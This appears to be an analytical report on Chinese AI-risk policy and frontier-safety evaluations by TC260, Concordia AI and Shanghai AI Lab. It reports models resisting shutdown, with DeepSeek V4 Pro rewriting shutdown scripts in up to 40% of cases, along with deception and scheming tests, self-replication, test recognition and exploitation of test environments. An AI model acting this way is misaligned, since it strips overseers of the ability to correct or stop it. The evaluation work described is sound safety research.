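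| Self-improving AI | Self-replication and self-awareness, but no self-improvement | No mention in Sheehan and Singer's account | A warning in the preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own development |
| Political content | First application risk, with a threat to "ideological security" | Still a central concern | Illegal output among the model and data risks; agents now come first among the application risks |

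In 2024, TC260 said that a future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It classed loss of control as an ethical risk. Its recommended technical measures for ethical risks were checks on training data and outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in important sectors. Only the emergency controls would have helped much against an AI that resisted people.

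Version 2.0 was more practical. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Version 3.0 also cites reports of models that had resisted shutdown. Shutdown controls are less reliable if a model can disable them, and TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour raises new problems for people who need to interrupt a system.

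In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 had already warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use CBRN weapons, and had proposed keeping sensitive material about them out of training data. The framework therefore changed less on weapons than some descriptions suggest. Sheehan and Singer, for example, present CBRN misuse as an important part of version 2.0's expansion.

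Version 2.0 described in more detail how the harm might happen. TC260 warned that terrorists could get weapons knowledge from a model that searches outside documents while it answers. Filtering the training data does not solve this, because the model may later find the dangerous information in one of those documents.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 warns that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which can then help build even better AI. The committee wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

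A summary published with Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says that AI "may" show a self-accelerating trend, while the Chinese text says the trend has already appeared. However, TC260 gives no example or measurement in the preface and asks only for attention and vigilance. It raises the trend as a longer-term concern, after the more immediate danger of automated cyberattacks.

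Political content has moved down the list of application risks. TC260's 2024 list began with false and harmful content and had a separate entry on "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread fake news and shape public opinion. The 2026 list begins with agents, robots and cyberattacks. The change reflects new developments in the technology and probably does not mean that the regulator has relaxed its control of content. Sheehan and Singer expected content to stay at the front of China's binding rules even as the framework grew to cover other dangers.

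### Two other official lists from September 2026

The CAC also listed AI risks that month. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity bureau, told a press conference that AI faced five main security risks, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Nine days later, probably in response to this briefing, Concordia AI published a newsletter with the headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

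On 13 September, the day before version 3.0 came out, Caixin reported on an essay by State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry handles counter-espionage. Chen names six categories of AI risk, and the finance site JRJ reproduced his account of them.

He begins with political security, writing that hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in large numbers, which threatens China's political system and official ideology. He notes that AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026. Cowhig (2026) explains in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that networks of automated accounts could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power because they can imitate human discussion on an industrial scale.

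Chen's second category is cyberattacks. He cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI can now find software vulnerabilities in bulk and link them into complete attacks, which endangers China's critical infrastructure. His third category is espionage and leaks. He writes that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and that Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products. He adds that open-source agents such as OpenClaw, nicknamed "Lobster" in China, can let outsiders take control of a device.

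The fourth category is an imbalance in technology, which Chen blames on countries that restrict exports and dominate industry standards in the name of national security. The fifth is pressure on social governance, including opaque algorithms, bias and unclear responsibility for automated decisions. The sixth is war. He describes how AI helped combine intelligence and identify targets in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

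Chen does not say which of these categories he considers most important, so their order is the only clue. That order is a better guide to his ministry's priorities than to the whole government's, since a minister of state security has obvious reasons to start with political threats.

His list overlaps with TC260's on cyberattacks, data leaks, foreign technology controls and opaque algorithms, but none of his six categories is loss of control. Most of them concern a person, an intelligence agency or a foreign government using AI against China, whereas TC260 also worries about what the AI system itself might do.

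China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, which suggests he thinks the existing arrangements are not enough. If China builds that system around his list, it will need better counter-espionage and stronger cyber defences. To cover TC260's list, it would also need people who can test whether an AI agent stops when told to.

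## Concordia AI's reports on the state of AI safety in China

Concordia AI's main publication on Chinese views of AI risk is *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of long reports with editions in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. Concordia AI argues that Chinese concern about frontier risks is real and growing. It has good evidence that the concern is growing, but it is much harder to tell how far the concern affects what the government and companies do.

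### Who pays Concordia AI and whom it advises

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) describe Concordia AI as a certified social enterprise, the only one in China that works on AI safety and governance. This is a self-description, since they wrote the report for Concordia AI, where Tse is chief executive. They do not name the certifying body. They say that no government or political group funds Concordia AI, and that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

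They disclose these fees as a possible conflict of interest and say that none of the paid work was related to the report. But they don't name the clients or give the amounts, so readers can't check whether any of the companies whose safety practices they discuss was also a client. DeepSeek, one of those companies, became a client later.

Consulting may be one of the few ways to pay for this work in China. A foreign nonprofit that wants to finance activities there must register an office or go through a Chinese partner, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Since 2023, the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. EconoTimes summarizes an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk by Nick Corvino, who thinks that the rules and the funding structure favour established institutions,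 and that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". The available figures aren't detailed enough to check this. One estimate of Chinese donations in 2023 puts scientific research at 14.6 billion yuan, just under 10% of the total, but doesn't list AI safety separately.

Concordia AI addresses both Chinese and foreign audiences. In China, it is deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee in the industry alliance that CAICT manages. It has also given policy advice, organised lectures and run a fellowship on AI safety and alignment. It hosted its own safety and governance forum at the 2025 WAIC, according to its *Special Edition* on the event. For foreigners, it translates the views of Chinese experts. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia AI briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026.

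These roles give Concordia AI unusual access, but also mean it sometimes reports on its own partners. Zhou, Ng and Tse judged that the alliance's safety committee had done more on frontier safety than any other group in the alliance. This appears to be the committee that Concordia AI advises. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published a strategy for reducing frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats it as one of the more encouraging developments that year, and notes that Concordia AI was the lab's partner.

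### What the reports cover

The 2024 edition has more than 100 slides on technical research, China's positions abroad, domestic policy, company practice, expert views and public opinion. Zhou, Ng and Tse limit it to risks from frontier AI, which they define to include general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as some models for bioengineering. They count GPT-3.5 as frontier AI but not GPT-3. They exclude AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they consider it a low-risk narrow system.

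The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Concordia AI's reports cover safety, which they define as protection against broadly harmful consequences such as accidents and misuse. This includes AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The reports leave out autonomous weapons and most security work, such as protecting a model's weights and data from theft. Where a Chinese text could mean either safety or security, they use "safety/security".

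This makes the series much narrower than TC260's list of risks. Someone who reads only Concordia AI could easily overestimate how much of the Chinese discussion is about catastrophe, because the reports pass over much of what regulators work on. Zhou, Ng and Tse reduce this danger by often noting when a standard or committee deals mainly with content or data.

The evidence in the six areas varies widely in quality. Concordia AI maintains databases on policy and research that readers can check, and another on unofficial and semi-official dialogues between China and Western countries. It found eight dialogues on AI between 2022 and May 2024, only two of which were mainly about frontier safety. It had very little evidence on public opinion. The one new poll in the 2024 edition, by the state-backed outlet The Paper, found that 63% of respondents agreed AI's continued development might lead to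 loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. Zhou, Ng and Tse tell readers to treat all such polls with caution.

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition together with an interactive companion website. The new edition also brought the research counts up to date.

### How Concordia AI counts safety research

Concordia AI counts a paper if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and it studies the safety of frontier models, which in practice means large models or AI for scientific research. Preprints are included. It sorts the papers by research direction, mainly alignment, robustness (how well a model withstands attacks), evaluations, interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), and "systemic safety", which includes misuse in science and the detection of fake images. In the 2024 edition, alignment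 was the most common subject and there was little work on interpretability.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule |
| Following six months | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The first two rows come from Zhou, Ng and Tse, except the figure of 13 groups, which is from the October 2023 edition. EconoTimes took the later figures from the 2026 edition.

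To identify key groups in 2024, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these people usually guide the research. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among those names on three or more papers. Under this rule, Concordia AI dropped five groups from its 2023 list, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

Most of the eleven groups were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua had Huang Minlie's group and a language processing lab. Peking University had an alignment group and a computer vision lab, whose researchers found they could read a language model's representation of other people's beliefs from its internal activity. Fudan's language processing group studied how models misuse tools, among other subjects. Outside the universities, the list included Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, which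 helped build a test of whether people could misuse AI in chemistry. By the 2026 edition, 20 of the 28 key groups were at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

### What the counts can show

The monthly figure rose more than ninefold in about three years. The table compares averages with single months, but the increase is far too large for one busy month to explain. China clearly has many more people publishing on the safety of large models than in 2023.

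However, the whole field grew over the same period, and the counts do not include the total number of Chinese papers on large models. If that total also rose by almost 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, safety research only kept its share. The rule that a paper must be about frontier models also exaggerates the early growth. A researcher who attacked small image classifiers in 2022 and chatbots in 2024 would have entered the count without becoming more interested in safety. Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge that the rule excludes many safety papers on smaller models, which they accepted to get a clearer dataset.

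The number of key groups is an even weaker measure of growth, because if the threshold stayed at three papers, more groups would pass it as everyone published more.

"Frontier safety" also covers a wider range of work than the phrase suggests. The 2024 edition includes research on watermarks and deepfake detection, which is useful but has little to do with losing control of AI. It also includes FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark that tests models partly for Chinese values such as harmony. Such tests can be political in China. The China Media Project describes one set of sample safety questions in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. Concordia AI sorts the papers by research method rather than by risk, so its categories don't show how much work China does on loss of control.

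"Chinese" is also a loose term here. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant safety work were based in the United States. The counts therefore partly measure what Chinese researchers can do, which interests foreign collaborators, but they are a weaker guide to what China has chosen to support.

As evidence of quality, Zhou, Ng and Tse note that eight of the eleven groups had a leading safety researcher who had been nominated for a major conference's best-paper award or ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in the field. They call these measures incomplete and lagging, and the citation data ended in 2022. The honours show that capable people had moved into safety research, but they were mostly for earlier work and are weak evidence of the safety papers' quality.

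Published research also doesn't show that companies use it. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for 31 of 857 Chinese model releases.

### The case that concern is real and growing

The best evidence for Concordia AI's thesis is in texts that Chinese officials and experts wrote for each other. Speeches to foreigners are the weakest evidence, since an official who praises safety at an international summit may only want China to look responsible. For example, in February 2025, the government replaced its 2005 national emergency response plan with a new one that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Three days later, Xi Jinping told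 a study session of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, that AI safety was a critical part of national security.

Experts have also raised AI risks with political audiences. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that Gao Wen, who had lectured Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, warned in late 2023 that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. His warning appeared in newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, raised the risk of losing control of AI in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body.

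The standards bodies then began to turn such warnings into plans. TC260's draft of January 2025 mapped 24 existing and future standards and included plans for new ones on loss of control, alignment and the safety of agents. By early 2026, TC260 had a working group devoted to AI safety, which AI Safety in China took as a sign that the committee was giving the subject higher priority. The number of safety papers was rising over the same period. Party leaders, standards writers and university researchers have different reasons to talk about frontier risk, so their growing attention to it is better evidence of concern than any single text.

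Concordia AI also closely tracks new official phrases. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI noted that top officials rarely use the term for a specific risk, and that its use in finance had often coincided with government action. A few months later, *AI Safety in China #20* reported that the government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI for the first time.

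Ng pointed out that companies already have to assess the safety of their own generative AI services when they register them with the government. If regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could plausibly add that risk to the existing assessment without building a new system.

Some outside observers have reached similar conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks from frontier AI more concretely while also investing heavily in AI. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

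### Does Concordia AI select the encouraging signs?

Concordia AI has reasons to want its thesis to be true. Part of its mission is to promote international cooperation, and foreigners have little reason to cooperate on safety with a country they think doesn't care about it. It also needs good relations with the institutions it describes.

Even an honest analyst can end up with a skewed selection of evidence. An analyst who searches official texts for references to frontier risk will probably find more every year simply because officials write more about AI. New phrases are a particular problem because the first use of a strong phrase makes a good newsletter item, but hardly anyone notices when officials stop using one.

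Some of Concordia AI's hopeful assessments from early 2025 can now be checked. It called the safety pledge by 17 companies the strongest collective position yet from Chinese industry, and thought CAICT's requests for details showed that CAICT was serious about carrying out the pledge. CAICT did follow up, and most of the signatories disclosed something. But AI Frontiers found in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments, and that none of the Chinese companies that had made separate promises at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere had a mixed record too.

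The reading of "gray rhino" has proved only partly correct. TC260 has since given loss of control more prominence, but it did so in its voluntary framework. Concordia AI also saw a "promising signal" in the industry ministry's plan to finish a set of AI standards, some relevant to frontier risks, within two to three years. The earliest deadline is in 2027.

Concordia AI does report evidence against its thesis. AI Safety in China told English readers about CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of loss of control. The same issue noted that China's arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other weapons or cyber risks from AI. Concordia AI's own tests of Chinese models also often produce alarming results, but these are weaker evidence that it isn't reporting selectively, because such results help an organisation that wants people to take AI safety seriously.

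Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledged that Chinese concern about AI safety had limits in 2024. They found no apparent focus on frontier safety among the top leaders, who were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, and no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. The industry associations worked mainly on content and data. Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek had described how they trained their models to avoid harmful content, but had not described any tests for more severe risks. The experts who agreed with foreign scientists on "red lines" for AI were influential but few. Ant Group said that nearly 20% of its large-model staff worked on ethics, but Zhou, Ng and Tse noted that outsiders could not verify this. One of the first state research grants to include value alignment was worth about $400,000 in total.

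Later issues of the newsletter contain similar caveats. In early 2025, Concordia AI wrote that the domestic mandate of the China AI Safety and Development Association was unclear and that a national AI law appeared distant. That autumn, AI Safety in China observed that talks at APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, seemed to be more about developing AI than making it safe.

Given these admissions, it is hard to accuse the reports as a whole of cherry-picking. Their headline claim is easier to dispute, because "concern" can mean several things. Chinese leaders can take loss of control seriously and still believe they can manage it, which is how CNA describes the common view among policymakers. They can also be concerned and refuse to slow down. When Ng and Tse visited the United States in 2026, researchers there particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development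 if America did the same. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry had recently dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Yet that same month Xi said that AI must stay under human control.

Concordia AI's evidence is therefore strong on what Chinese officials and researchers write about, but much weaker on what they would give up for safety. If a regulator used Ng's registration system to require tests of whether models help with biological weapons, that would be better evidence of concern than another new phrase in an official speech, because it would place a real burden on Chinese companies.

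## The view that severe frontier risks need thresholds and tests now

CAICT gives loss of control a medium-low priority because it thinks the danger is unlikely in the near term. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI think this is a reason to start measuring now. They want developers to decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous, test new models for them, and stop if a model has one.

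The case for this view starts with harms that nobody could undo. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes most AI safety work as reactive, meaning that developers build a model, find its weaknesses and then fix them. That approach is fine for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but a fix would come too late if a system had already helped someone make a biological weapon or copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach.

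AI also improves quickly. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the American evaluator METR that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the tasks become more than three times as long in a year. A judgement that some danger is unlikely in the near term may therefore be out of date before the next annual report.

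Some scientists think early signs of severe risks have already appeared. In July 2025, a group that included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Geoffrey Hinton signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which warned that some AI systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements from the same series of dialogues had mostly described such risks as future ones. A few days after the signing, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, told the WAIC audience that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict and control.

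CAICT acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how likely someone is to use AI for biological or chemical weapons. Tests would also help with this, because they can show whether a model has an ability needed to cause that harm, though not how likely the harm is. It is better to set the threshold before the results come in, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

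CAICT could reply that testers have limited time, and that hallucinations and data leaks hurt people today. Tests for these harms and tests for severe risks can share a lot of staff and equipment, though the concern about budgets is fair. A more serious objection is that tests for severe risks may be poor, so a pass makes people feel safer than they are. The lab's and Concordia AI's own results partly support this objection.

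Researchers outside Shanghai have also published frontier-risk tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, first presented the "45-degree law" at WAIC in 2024. It is the principle that AI safety should improve at the same rate as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, this path is a straight line at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation from the line but think safety has fallen far behind. They call the result "crippled AI", meaning powerful systems with weak protection.

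The red lines are in the lower right of this graph, where AI is very capable but not very safe. Yang and colleagues take five examples from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that later produced the Shanghai Consensus. The five are AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks, or deceives people. An earlier yellow line marks where a system is getting close to a red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while models above it need much stronger evidence that they are safe.

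They also propose three layers of technical work to bring safety back to the line. In the first, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour or remove harmful knowledge from it. In the second, people can follow the model's reasoning as it runs and step in to correct it. In the third, the model examines its own decisions and considers what would have happened had it chosen differently. Current models mostly rely on the first two layers, although Yang and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 had a basic form of the third.

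The graph's axes have no common unit. If a model's exam score and its rate of refusing harmful requests both rise by ten points, that doesn't show that capability and safety have progressed equally. Even equal progress might not be enough, because slightly better safeguards won't keep a model safe once it can help design a dangerous virus. The law is therefore more useful as a general aim than as a measurement, and practical decisions depend mostly on the thresholds.

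The law has had some political success. According to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's state planning agency, praised it at WAIC in 2025 as a leading domestic example of thinking on frontier safety. The law doesn't specify whether a country that has fallen below the line should slow down its AI or speed up its safety work. This probably makes it more appealing to officials, who have promised to promote both AI development and safety.

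### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI set out a procedure for applying this principle in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released at WAIC in July 2025. Its six stages are identifying the risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results against the thresholds, reducing the risks, and governing the whole process. The framework sorts risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks, which come from the way many AI systems and people interact.

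To set the thresholds, the lab and Concordia AI ask how a harm could happen. They consider where and how people use the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model would have to be able to do (the enabling capability). For a biological attack, these might be a public chatbot with little monitoring, a small group without much laboratory experience, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. The red line is an outcome that society can't accept, and the yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it.

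The two lines divide models into three zones, which Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, defines as follows:

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red line | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model and how |
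| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

The choice in the last row matters a lot. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, the company may only need to keep the model to itself. But if the danger is that the model will escape human control, suspending deployment alone would not be enough, because the model could escape from inside the company.

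The framework is voluntary, and the lab cannot make another company suspend anything. The framework has since reached version 2.0, and in November 2026 Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The companion keeps the red and yellow lines but adds a fourth consideration, society's resilience to the harm. It also calls for the tests to trigger action sooner for these models, because the developer loses control of them after release.

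### What the lab found in 18 models

The lab released a technical report alongside the framework. Its researchers tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, first measuring each model's general abilities on 12 benchmarks. Thirteen of the models were open-weight, mainly from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. The other five were GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

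None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and all were in the green zone for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. For most other domains, Shanghai AI Lab gives results for "most" or "several" models, without exact numbers. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the report, with newer models and tests in five of the seven domains.

| Domain | Zones in July 2025 | Added in version 1.5 |
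|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green | 17 more complex environments for simulated attacks |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Bad training data, even at 1–5% of the total, made models dishonest in other areas |
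| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A test in which the agent faces termination |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone | No update |

On biological risk, the lab said that without more detailed study of how an attack might happen, it couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, which is a more cautious finding than saying they had crossed it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who think a model is safe, which is sensible when the possible harm is so large.

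The result for uncontrolled AI research is less reassuring than it looks. The lab tested whether models pretended to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. This test of deception provides little evidence of how well a model could do AI research on its own, which also matters a great deal if the worry is that AI will speed up its own development.

The main finding, that no tested model was in the red zone, also does not cover the whole frontier of the time. The lab did not test OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were both available that summer and stronger than the models it chose from those companies. The lab also noticed that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models, the pattern the 45-degree law is supposed to prevent.

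For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues chose 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Seven were open-weight and six were closed, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the 13 came from DeepSeek. The 2025 overview gave a zone for nearly every experiment, but the overview in version 1.5 gives none. This makes it much harder to see whether the frontier has moved from green to yellow, which the zones were meant to show.

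Version 1.5 gives more attention to remedies. Liu and colleagues trained models to resist persuasion, which cut the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62% without reducing their general abilities. They also found that pitting an attacking AI against a defending one helped repair software weaknesses. Simple reminders to behave safely gave agents only superficial protection against bad habits. The researchers watched OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear sign that taking part made them less safe.

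### From a cyber test to a green zone

Cyber offence is an example of how the lab gets from a score to a zone. The outcome to avoid might be a large attack that shuts down hospitals or power stations. AI could help a person who lacks some of the necessary skills, or it could carry out the attack by itself. The lab tests these two abilities separately.

For the first, it uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a server and find hidden text. Each challenge needs a skill a real attacker would use, such as analysing a program without its source code. Liu and colleagues took the challenges from the CyBench benchmark and ran the models as agents in a closed environment. The models quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at working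 out what had gone wrong.

For the second, the lab uses PACEbench, the test on simulated networks in which no model got past real defences in 2025. An attack on a hospital would need many steps to succeed, often against people trying to stop it. The lab therefore judged all 18 models in the 2025 report to be below the yellow line.

The last step, deciding whether a test score means a model has crossed the yellow line, takes judgement because the line describes a scenario. If a model solves 40% of the challenges, whether that is enough to help an inexperienced attacker depends on which ones it solves and what the attacker could have done without it. A low score also doesn't prove that the model can't do better, because better tools or more attempts may improve its results.

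### Concordia AI's risk indices

In late 2025, Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track trends that a technical report every few months can easily miss. Each quarter, it runs the same kinds of test on models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

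In each domain, Concordia AI gives a model two scores. The Capability Score comes from benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as CyBench or tests of whether a model can find mistakes in a biology experiment. The Safety Score comes from tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and answers honestly. The Risk Index combines the two, so a capable model gets a high index if its safeguards are weak but can get a low one if they are strong. Concordia AI's launch summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, doesn't give the formula.

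Percentage changes in the index are hard to interpret without knowing how Concordia AI calculates it. Suppose the index were capability multiplied by the gap between the safety score and 100%. A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90% would have an index of 8. If its safety score fell to 70%, its index would triple to 24, even with no change in capability. With a different formula, the same fall in safety might add only a few points.

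The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index reached by any model so far had risen over the past year in all four domains:

| Domain | Rise in the highest Risk Index over one year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures track the highest risk index recorded so far, so they can never fall. A rise means that a new model was riskier than any before it, not that the typical model had become more dangerous. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in every domain except loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

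The separate benchmark scores are easier to interpret, and some are worrying. The best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year on CyBench, and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software weaknesses. Four models did better than human experts at finding faults in biology protocols. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, so most of the models that combined high capability with low safety were reasoning models.

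Concordia AI has less direct evidence on loss of control. It uses a model's honesty as a proxy, because a dishonest model might hide what it can do or mislead people about its plans. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is worth measuring, but an honest model can still do something its users don't want, and a model that lies about a harmless subject may never resist control.

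In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a question about explosives and can easily check whether it does. Training a model not to deceive people during a long task is harder, because the deception may look like normal work until somebody examines it closely. Companies also face legal and commercial trouble when customers misuse their products, whereas few customers ask whether a chatbot would resist being shut down.

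Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026, and then announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The first report had found much smaller rises of 17 to 50%, but the change of version makes the figures harder to compare. If version 2.0 gives much more weight to models past the threshold, a small improvement in ability could cause a big jump in the index. The crossings would still be important, because a model that can do something dangerous for the first time matters more than one that gets slightly better at something it could already do.

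The platform's results are not fully independent confirmation of the lab's, because Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and its technical staff contributed to the 2025 report. A flaw in the shared approach to thresholds may affect both sets of results.

### The November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In November 2026 Concordia AI also published a more in-depth assessment of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, in five areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with an earlier version, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It tested the model with and without extra guardrails.

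Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software weaknesses but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thought it might make parts of laboratory work easier for people without the usual knowledge. It was worse than its predecessor at covert manipulation because its attempts were easier to spot. It also refused more often to persuade people on harmful topics, though still much less often than the other models.

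Some outside evidence supports the finding on ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that an American government centre found V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. But the centre tested general ability, and did so in April, before the version that Concordia AI assessed came out.

The model's safeguards were better than its predecessor's, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to its responses. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails out, so the results without them matter for open release.

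In the result that got the most attention, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) put the issue of human control in its headline. Concordia AI's other findings make an escape look unlikely for now, since the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods. But it appears to have the tendency, and the next version will probably have better skills, which is a good reason to test that version too.

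Concordia AI warns against taking the shutdown figures at face value because the model often recognised that it was in a test, especially on standard benchmarks for resisting shutdown and for harmful behaviour by agents. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaved better than usual because it knew people were watching, or too high if it treated the test as a puzzle or a story in which it was supposed to resist. The testers also saw some tendency to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although they found few cases where this gave the model an exact shortcut.

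A second group found something similar. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down. The group was probably Fangcun AI, which another outlet's copy of the same Reuters story lists among its keywords. The agreement makes it less likely that Concordia AI's result came from a mistake in its set-up, but test recognition could still affect both results.

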